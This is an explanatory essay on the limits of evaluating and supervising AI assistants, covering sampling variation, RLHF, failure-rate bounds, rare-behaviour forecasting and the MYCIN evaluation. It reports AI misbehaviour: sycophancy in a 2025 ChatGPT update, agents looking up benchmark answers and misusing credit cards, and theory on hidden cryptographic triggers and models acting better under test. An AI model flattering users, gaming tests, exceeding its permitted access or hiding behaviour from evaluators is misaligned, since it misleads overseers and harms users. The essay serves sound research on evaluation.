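# Can AI assistants be fully evaluated, and when does AI help improve human oversight?

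## What evaluating and supervising an AI assistant involve

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers requests or carries out tasks of almost any kind. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each runs on a language model, a program first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. Evaluating an assistant means finding out how well it does what people ask and what harm it may do. Supervising it means judging its output and using those judgements to train it, test it or decide whether to release it.

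Older AI systems were easier to evaluate because most of them had one job. To test a fraud detector, for example, a bank sets aside some past transactions that it knows to be fraudulent or legitimate, runs the detector on them and counts the mistakes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that such a test works because it has an obvious target, its scope matches the system's actual use, and another evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. These conditions are harder to meet for a system that, in the words of the EU's AI Act, can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". An assistant's basic training rewarded it for filling in missing words, but nobody uses it for that, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and performance on a particular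 real task "often quite tenuous".

### Three requests

Suppose three people use the same AI assistant. One pastes in a short program that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, says it gives wrong results, and asks for a fix. Another is writing a history of her town and asks whether its first bridge opened in 1874. The third wants a eulogy for his father.

The program comes with unit tests, small scripts that software engineers have long written to run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. Huyen uses this same function as an example in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Given 15 and 20, it must return 5, and any other output is wrong. The check is mechanical, so nobody has to read or judge the code, but it covers only the chosen inputs. A function that always returned 5 would pass too, and only further tests would expose it.

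Whether the bridge opened in 1874 is a question with one correct answer. For others to score a judgement about it, the historian needs a reference answer, which is one that somebody has established as correct by independent means. Getting one may take her an afternoon in the county archive. The effort varies a great deal between questions. Anyone can check who the president of the United States is, and Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University quoted in *How Do You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM, considers short questions with little context fairly straightforward to check. Longer material can be much harder, and Huyen points out that to verify a fluent summary of a book, the reader may first have to read the book.

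The makers of benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems developers use to compare models, do this work once, in advance, when they write the answer key. If the questions are multiple-choice, scoring only requires comparing one letter with another. However, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), multiple-choice questions rarely resemble the interactive, open-ended way people use these systems.

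The eulogy can't be checked mechanically or against an answer key. Writing it is an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable answers and no complete list of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates this by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, is better, a question no fact can settle. Parts of a eulogy do have reference answers, such as the father's name and the year he married. An evaluator can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular request. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its items are hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, which a program could check. Others are principles, such as informative and engaging language, which a person still has to judge. For the eulogy, that person is the son who will read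 it aloud, and his sister may disagree with him.

Most requests from ordinary users are more like the bridge or the eulogy than the program. According to OpenAI's 2025 figures, about three-quarters of consumer ChatGPT conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing, and a small share concern coding. Evaluation, however, has favoured tasks that a machine can check. Huyen compares building only what one can measure to looking for a lost key under the lamppost.

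### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the choice is random at any temperature above zero, while at zero the software should always pick the most likely token. Choosing "Dad" instead of "My father" early in a eulogy can change the rest of it. Such differences between a model's answers to the same request are called sampling variation.

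Setting the temperature to zero ought to end the variation, and often it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers round when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of the additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

The order in which the model adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on how many other people are using it at that moment. A different order can change the result slightly, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. When Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

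Users cannot turn off the randomness in many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. It reports that OpenAI's own interface rejects that setting for its reasoning models, and that an intermediary service accepts the same request without an error but leaves the model's default randomness on.

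An evaluator who looks at one answer has therefore seen only one of the answers the assistant might give. Programming benchmarks deal with this through a score called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes all its tests. A model that solves five problems out of ten with three attempts at each has a pass@3 of 50 percent. This makes sense because the tests identify the good attempts. The historian who asks three times and gets two yeses and a no has no test to identify the right answer, so she learns that the assistant is inconsistent on this point but learns little about the bridge.

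### Where human judgement comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for training an assistant on people's judgements. In Lambert's account it has three steps. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. They then show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers based on these preferences. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The people in the second step only compare answers, so the one they prefer may still be wrong.

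For the eulogy, some form of human comparison is hard to avoid. For the program, developers can instead reward the model whenever its code passes the tests, which is one form of a newer method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can also ask another AI model for the preference. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. If that is right, collecting more labels reduces the noise from human labels but does much less to correct the bias in AI labels, because errors in the same direction do not average out.

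An overseer is a person whose judgement of an AI output is used to train, test or approve the system. The raters in RLHF are overseers, and so are the people who try out a model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how their judgements combine. Before an update to ChatGPT, the company ran automated test sets, and experienced staff talked to the new model in what they called "vibe checks". A small number of users then received the update in an A/B test, which let the company compare versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

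In April 2025 these signals conflicted. OpenAI's updated model did well on the test sets and users in the trial seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and go along with whatever they believe or feel. It released the update anyway and began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. Part of the cause was probably a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Even careful, honest ratings could therefore cause the problem, because users were reporting what they liked and the company treated that as a sign of quality.

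Even with larger sets of tests, the final decision still depends on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which records the models' tests at release, gives a conclusion about how far the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, then adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty".

### What "holistic" and "evaluated" can mean

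A holistic evaluation is meant to judge an assistant's behaviour across tasks and qualities, instead of on one task. People use the word "holistic" for two different aims.

One part of evaluating an AI assistant is testing it broadly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a common test system for AI agents, which are assistants that use software tools over many steps, and ran them on tasks from coding to customer service. They also inspected the agents' logs with a language model's help and found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the problem, and some had misused credit cards while booking flights. A success score would not reveal either behaviour. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) covers a wider range, with five levels of evaluation that run from single questions and open-ended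 chat to a few long real-world tasks whose results people analyse in prose.

The other ambition is assurance, a justified claim about how the system will behave overall, including on requests that nobody has tried. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, want a safety assessment "as comprehensive and robust as possible", and they distinguish two kinds of test at Google DeepMind. Developers run development evaluations repeatedly to improve the model. Assurance evaluations use prompts that the development team has not seen, and they take place before the decision to release. The separation matters because a team that tunes its model to a familiar test can raise the score without improving much else. Testing more kinds of request helps with assurance, but an evaluator still needs an argument that the results will hold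 for requests that were not tested.

How strong that argument must be depends on what "evaluated" means, and people who disagree about whether anyone can evaluate an assistant often mean different things by the word.

A complete test covers every case. A computer can run one on a divisor function that accepts only two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, because there are a million possible pairs. A complete test of an assistant would have to cover every request anyone might type and, for each request, every answer that random sampling might produce.

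A bounded failure rate is a more modest claim, that failures are rarer than some stated rate. For example, an evaluator might try to show that an assistant gives false answers to fewer than one in a hundred questions about local history. This requires a defined population of questions, a large enough sample from it, and a way to recognise failures. Recognising failures is expensive for bridges, and it is unclear how to do it for eulogies, beyond spotting a misspelt name or a wrong date.

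A useful forecast predicts behaviour on new cases better than guessing would. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents this simulation as a forecast of misaligned behaviour, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. Forecasts can be useful and still miss a good deal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. The two models that lead Epoch's benchmark index are roughly level on it, but their scores on these tasks differed by 17 points, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

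Sceptics who say that nobody can fully evaluate an assistant usually mean that a complete test is impossible, which is true. A developer can accept this and still say that it has evaluated its model, because it is usually offering a forecast, which may also be right. OpenAI accepted the sceptics' point without giving up testing when it wrote, after the sycophancy episode, that "Our evals won't catch everything". Any remaining disagreement is most likely about the bounded failure rate, meaning whether anyone can say how often the assistant goes wrong, and on what.

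### When the judge knows less than the system

Evaluating and supervising an assistant both require someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Huyen observes that most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics, so evaluating a capable model is like a student marking the teacher's work. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate when the system knows more than its supervisor. Many of these methods give the supervisor an AI assistant, which might find documents about the bridge, point out a weak step in another assistant's reasoning, or argue the opposite case.

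A cheaper option is to use an AI judge, a model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. It can assess a book summary in seconds, but Huyen warns that the same judge with the same instructions may give different scores on two runs. In an experiment that Huyen cites, adding worked examples to the instructions raised the consistency of GPT-4, a model from 2023, from 65 to 77.5 percent. A consistent judge may still make the same mistake every time. Judges also change, so if an application's coherence score rises from 90 to 92 percent in a month, the application may have improved, or a colleague may have edited the judge's instructions.

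The first question is how far anyone can evaluate a system that takes on an unlimited range of tasks and may answer the same request differently each time. The second is when AI helps the people who judge its output become more accurate, instead of adding another judge that nobody has checked. The two are hard to separate because, where no mechanical check exists, an evaluation is only as good as its judge, and an AI helper also needs evaluating. The historian could ask a second assistant whether the first was right about 1874. To know how much to trust its agreement, she would need to know how often it is right about such things, and somebody can find that out only by checking the archive for a fair number of other bridges.

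## Theory: how much a finite test can establish

### More inputs than anyone can try

The simplest argument against a complete test is that there are too many possible messages to try. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of exactly twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if a writer has just ten sensible choices at each of twenty words, there are still 10²⁰ possible requests. An evaluator who tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Each request would also need many repetitions, because the model's response can vary each time.

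Computer scientists met this problem in much smaller devices long before language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications. Each took only tens of microseconds, but he calculated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

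The circuit would perform only a negligible share of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Similarly, people will type only a minute fraction of the possible requests to an AI assistant, and the evaluator cannot predict which ones.

Dijkstra's solution was to examine the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, a device known only by its inputs and outputs. In *On the reliability of programs*, he explains that an engineer who studies this structure may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This is sometimes possible for a rule-based system, because people wrote its rules and can read them. But an assistant's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has found a way to derive from them a guarantee that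 covers every request.

A general-purpose assistant needs even more tests, because users can combine tasks as they like. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Suppose requests vary along several dimensions, such as subject, language, length and tone, and an evaluator wants to test every combination of ten values for each. Three dimensions would require 1,000 tests, and ten would require ten billion.

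Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks the continuity that would let an evaluator test a few points and infer what lies between them. Engineers can make this inference about bridges, because a bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold twenty. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress that an engineer can increase until something breaks.

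Language models can be just as uneven. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of a set of harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how often several small models would give a harmful answer. For the request "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?", they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would do so five times in a trillion. For the worst rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was about one in 670.

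### What a clean run allows

An evaluator can still bound the failure rate. A pollster does not have to ask every voter, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population.

Suppose that an assistant fails on a fraction p of requests. One randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5 percent:

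(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5 percent.

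| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An assistant that passes all 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, or 3 million failures in a billion requests. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone cannot establish that. Passing every test is also the best possible result, since a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.47 percent.

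To show that an assistant gives false answers to fewer than one in a hundred questions about local history, the historian would need to check 300 answers and find no errors. If each answer took an afternoon in the archive to check, this would take more than a working year. The questions would also have to be a random sample of those people ask. Three hundred rewordings of the question about the bridge would count for far less, because the tests would not be independent. The historian would also have to notice every false answer. Noticing only half of them would double the bound to two in a hundred.

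### Software that lives depend on

Engineers who certify aircraft ran into this limit on testing decades ago. For civil aircraft, they most often quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing a similar target would take. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

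1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ.

Flight-control software that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure per flight at 10⁻⁹, it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. The expected testing time before such a program fails is 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

Developers fix the bugs they find, and the resulting improvement may follow a trend that they can extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

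Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives a further t hours comes out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers must either test the program for a billion hours or already have good reason to trust it.

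People offer several reasons to trust a program beyond what its tests can show. One is the developer's record. If ten products out of ten have succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8 percent. Even that assumes the new product is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of likeness between programs. Another reason is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so the engineer needs another long failure-free run after each one. Developers who retrain an assistant to remove a bad behaviour probably face a worse form of this problem, because training can change its answers to unrelated requests.

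The safety profession has largely accepted the point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineers behind IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, acknowledged in 2010 that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

General-purpose chat assistants don't have to meet an aircraft standard, though. Littlewood and Strigini were confident that engineers could measure lower levels of reliability, and often predict them accurately, as long as the test cases were statistically representative of real use. They also observed that modest reliability is sometimes enough. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients.

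### A failure that the tests never meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes precisely what happens when test cases are not representative, using a deliberately difficult case. A safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, which are rare in testing and common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developers tested it mostly on clear roads and whose owner lives where it snows.

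Four quantities describe the problem:

- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger, or a lower limit on it.
- L is the extra harm that the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

The evaluator sees only outputs and has to estimate the average harm in real use.

A random test misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the evaluator has seen exactly what either model would have produced and cannot know which one is on the bench. Yet their average harm in use differs by at least δL. Any estimate the evaluator gives will be on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the two models. If each model is equally likely, that happens half the time, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap.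 Half of a half is a quarter, which gives the theorem. However the evaluator turns test results into an estimate, for at least one of the two models

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Hedging does not help, because an evaluator who names the midpoint is off by half the gap whichever model it is.

Suppose one input in 10,000 is a trigger in testing (ε = 0.0001) and one in five is a trigger in real use (δ = 0.2). The unsafe model always fails on a trigger and never otherwise (L = 1), and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests. The chance that none of them is a trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The expected error is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. To have a 95 percent chance of testing at least one trigger, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests (3/ε, by the rule of three).

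The rule of three still holds in this example. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator concludes that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. This is correct for test inputs, where the unsafe model fails only 0.01 percent of the time, but the model fails on 20 percent of inputs in real use.

Good evaluators also choose their questions and follow up on suspicious answers. Srivastava therefore scatters the triggers with a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random. Whatever the evaluator has learned so far, the next query has the same probability ε of being a trigger, and the chance that m queries include one is at most mε. The lower bound becomes

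expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same ε, L and m, this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. Triggers scattered at random are as rare in real use as in testing, so the unsafe model does little harm in real use. The theorem implies that skill does not help an evaluator find patternless failures faster, but not that a skilful evaluator would miss a failure rate of 20 percent.

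Srivastava uses cryptography to get the large gap back. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In the construction, the model's input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when the function turns the second part into the first. Anyone with the key can produce such inputs at will, so every input in real use could be a trigger (δ = 1). An evaluator without the key has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding. No feasible amount of testing would distinguish this model from a safe one. The proof requires that such functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function even forwards, because otherwise they could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and trigger the behaviour.

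Access to the model's internals can change the picture. Suppose the evaluator has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether an input has set off the bad behaviour. Let the probe be right on a fraction α₁ of triggers and α₀ of other inputs, and define its quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfection. To estimate the harm to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

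(18 / γ²r²) ln(12/η)

samples from testing and as many from real use. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, has dropped out. With a probe that is right 90 percent of the time in both directions, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 62,000.

However, this result depends heavily on the samples from real use. In the numerical example, one real request in five is a trigger, so an evaluator with just fourteen real requests would have a 95 percent chance of seeing one without looking inside the model. The theorem also assumes that the probe's accuracy is known, and measuring it requires already having examples of the bad behaviour. Dijkstra's argument for looking inside is more general. The comparison that triggers the misbehaviour must happen somewhere in the model, and an evaluator who can find it there doesn't need to guess the key.

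### Worst cases and typical cases

Srivastava's lower bounds are worst-case claims that every way of testing fails on some model. A typical-case claim is about the models developers actually train, and it needs evidence from those models. Srivastava writes that the bounds "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning", meaning hidden triggers.

The kind of claim an evaluator needs depends on what they are worried about. They should plan for the worst case if someone may have planted a hidden trigger, or if the model can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. A historian who wants to know how often an assistant gets dates wrong faces neither problem, so an estimate is reasonable even though someone could in principle build a model that answers correctly only when she is checking.

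Real unsafe models usually show some signs of unsafe behavior outside their triggers, whereas the theorems assume they show none. For example, a model that almost always refuses a request will occasionally answer it, and evaluators can measure the frequency of these slips before any serious failure appears.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a method for forecasting rare unwanted behaviour. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the behaviour. A pass-or-fail test would treat two queries alike if both had produced only refusals so far, even if one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting the behaviour and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

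Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that the fraction S of queries scoring above ψ follows a simple law when ψ is high:

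ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Among n queries, the highest score should lie near the level that a fraction 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S = 1/n and solving gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set. They then set n to its much larger value in real use and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits the behaviour one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in ten thousand (10⁻⁴), so that −ln p has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries will elicit the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer therefore has grounds to expect a harmful answer before anyone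 has seen one.

To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They made forecasts from a small share of the queries and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

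Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 people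 each send a request with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63 percent.

Sampling full answers takes a lot of computation when the harmful ones are rare. Angell and colleagues addressed this problem in April 2026. To measure it, they first had five small open models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. The most likely answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

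An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63 percent of the requests. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since the total was only 17.9 percent. But the error rate is hard to measure at this scale, so it is unclear how much of each model's rise is real.

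Their cheaper method is importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, which produces harmful answers often. They sample from that version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = average of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ],

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. For example, if half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of about that size from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary answers would most likely contain no harmful one at all. This is a practical case of internal access reducing the number of tests,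 and it is closed to anyone who can only send requests and read replies.

The researchers also used estimates from a random 30 percent of 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests to predict how likely the rest were to include at least one above a given level of risk. The predictions matched the results well, but the test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so for almost every remaining query, the researchers had already measured other rewordings of the same request.

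Both forecasting methods assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and hope that developers can approximate it with records of past use or a small trial release. They also say it may fail because attackers adapt their queries to the model and users find new things to do with it. Neither method can extrapolate a trend for conditions that no test covered. If a model had a cryptographic trigger, for example, the elicitation probability in testing would be practically zero until somebody used the key.

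### Which claims survive

Nobody can test an assistant completely through its inputs and outputs alone, because there are too many possible requests, and faster computers will not change that. A complete guarantee would have to come from reasoning about the model's internals, and the probes and altered models described above provide only estimates.

A bounded failure rate survives, with a price for every way in which the tests differ from real use. One of Srivastava's results gives the price. If the test requests and the real ones differ by at most τ, roughly the share of real requests that are of a kind the tests did not cover, then after n clean tests

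failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + τ,

at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 clean tests and τ at 2 percent, the bound is 2.3 percent. A million clean tests would lower it only to just above 2 percent, so by then the evaluator would do better to find out what people are asking. In the example with the hidden trigger, τ is about 20 percent and the bound about 20.3, just above the unsafe model's true rate. Nothing in the test results reveals τ. An evaluator has to learn it from records of real use, which usually only the developer has.

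A useful forecast is the least demanding goal, and none of these arguments rules it out. Burden considers prediction the purpose of evaluation. But theory cannot establish how accurate forecasts are. That requires a record of past forecasts checked against what happened, and the record covers only the kinds of behaviour and model it includes. The 86 percent figure comes from such a record for requests about dangerous substances, put to Claude models from 2024, so it is little guide to how often a current assistant will give the wrong date for a bridge.

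## Rule-based systems: the engineering record as a contrast

The limits in the last section apply mainly to evaluators who see only a system's inputs and outputs. With a rule-based system, they can also read the rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built many such programs, known as expert systems, to give specialist advice. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) quotes a rule from ONCOCIN, a program that advised Stanford doctors on chemotherapy. If a patient is restarting treatment after doctors broke off a cycle, and the patient's blood counts don't call for a smaller dose, the rule sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous one.

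A doctor can read this rule and disagree with it. The program also applies it the same way every time, so anyone who finds a mistake can reproduce it, change the rule and confirm that the mistake is gone.

### Ten patients and eight judges

MYCIN, another Stanford expert system, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, including meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before the laboratory has identified the organism. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, partly because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of each prescription.

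A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They included the treatment each patient had actually received as the tenth prescription for that case.

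Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then acted as judges. For each patient, each judge wrote a recommendation and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | "Equivalent" or "acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
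|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the highest-rated faculty specialist. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, which is unsurprising because one of them was a student. The test's degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, indicate that it treated the eight judges as the sample. The result is therefore better evidence that other judges would also find differences among the prescribers than that the same ranking would hold for other patients.

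The judges accepted only a little over half of what the faculty specialists prescribed, although three of those five specialists would have qualified as judges themselves. In three cases, MYCIN's prescription did not get approval from a majority of the judges. It had prescribed penicillin alone in all three, and most of the judges who objected probably wanted a second drug, since they tended to prescribe two. In one of these cases the judges split four to four. Half had prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other half had added chloramphenicol until the laboratory identified the organism.

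MYCIN's treatment would have worked against the organism in every case that had a treatable one, so the 35 percent of ratings that went against it is not an error rate. The judges disagreed about how many possible infections a doctor should cover before the laboratory reports. More drugs cover more possibilities but have more toxic effects. The county hospital's own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. The judges disagreed even though they were specialists assessing the treatment of a dangerous infection from the same written facts, where disagreement is less expected than in judging creative writing.

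Ten cases are also very few. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a program that misses no treatable organism in ten random cases could still miss one in up to 26 percent of cases, and these cases were not random. Yu and colleagues kept the number small because each judge had to study ten complicated histories and rate 100 prescriptions, work that MYCIN's readable rules did not reduce.

### Looking for gaps in the rules

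Some mistakes in a set of rules can be detected without a patient or a judge. Suwa and colleagues observed that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors, so they wrote a program to inspect ONCOCIN's rules directly. It looks for conflicts, where two rules apply to the same situation and give different results; redundant rules, which give the same result in the same situation; and situations that need a result but have no rule.

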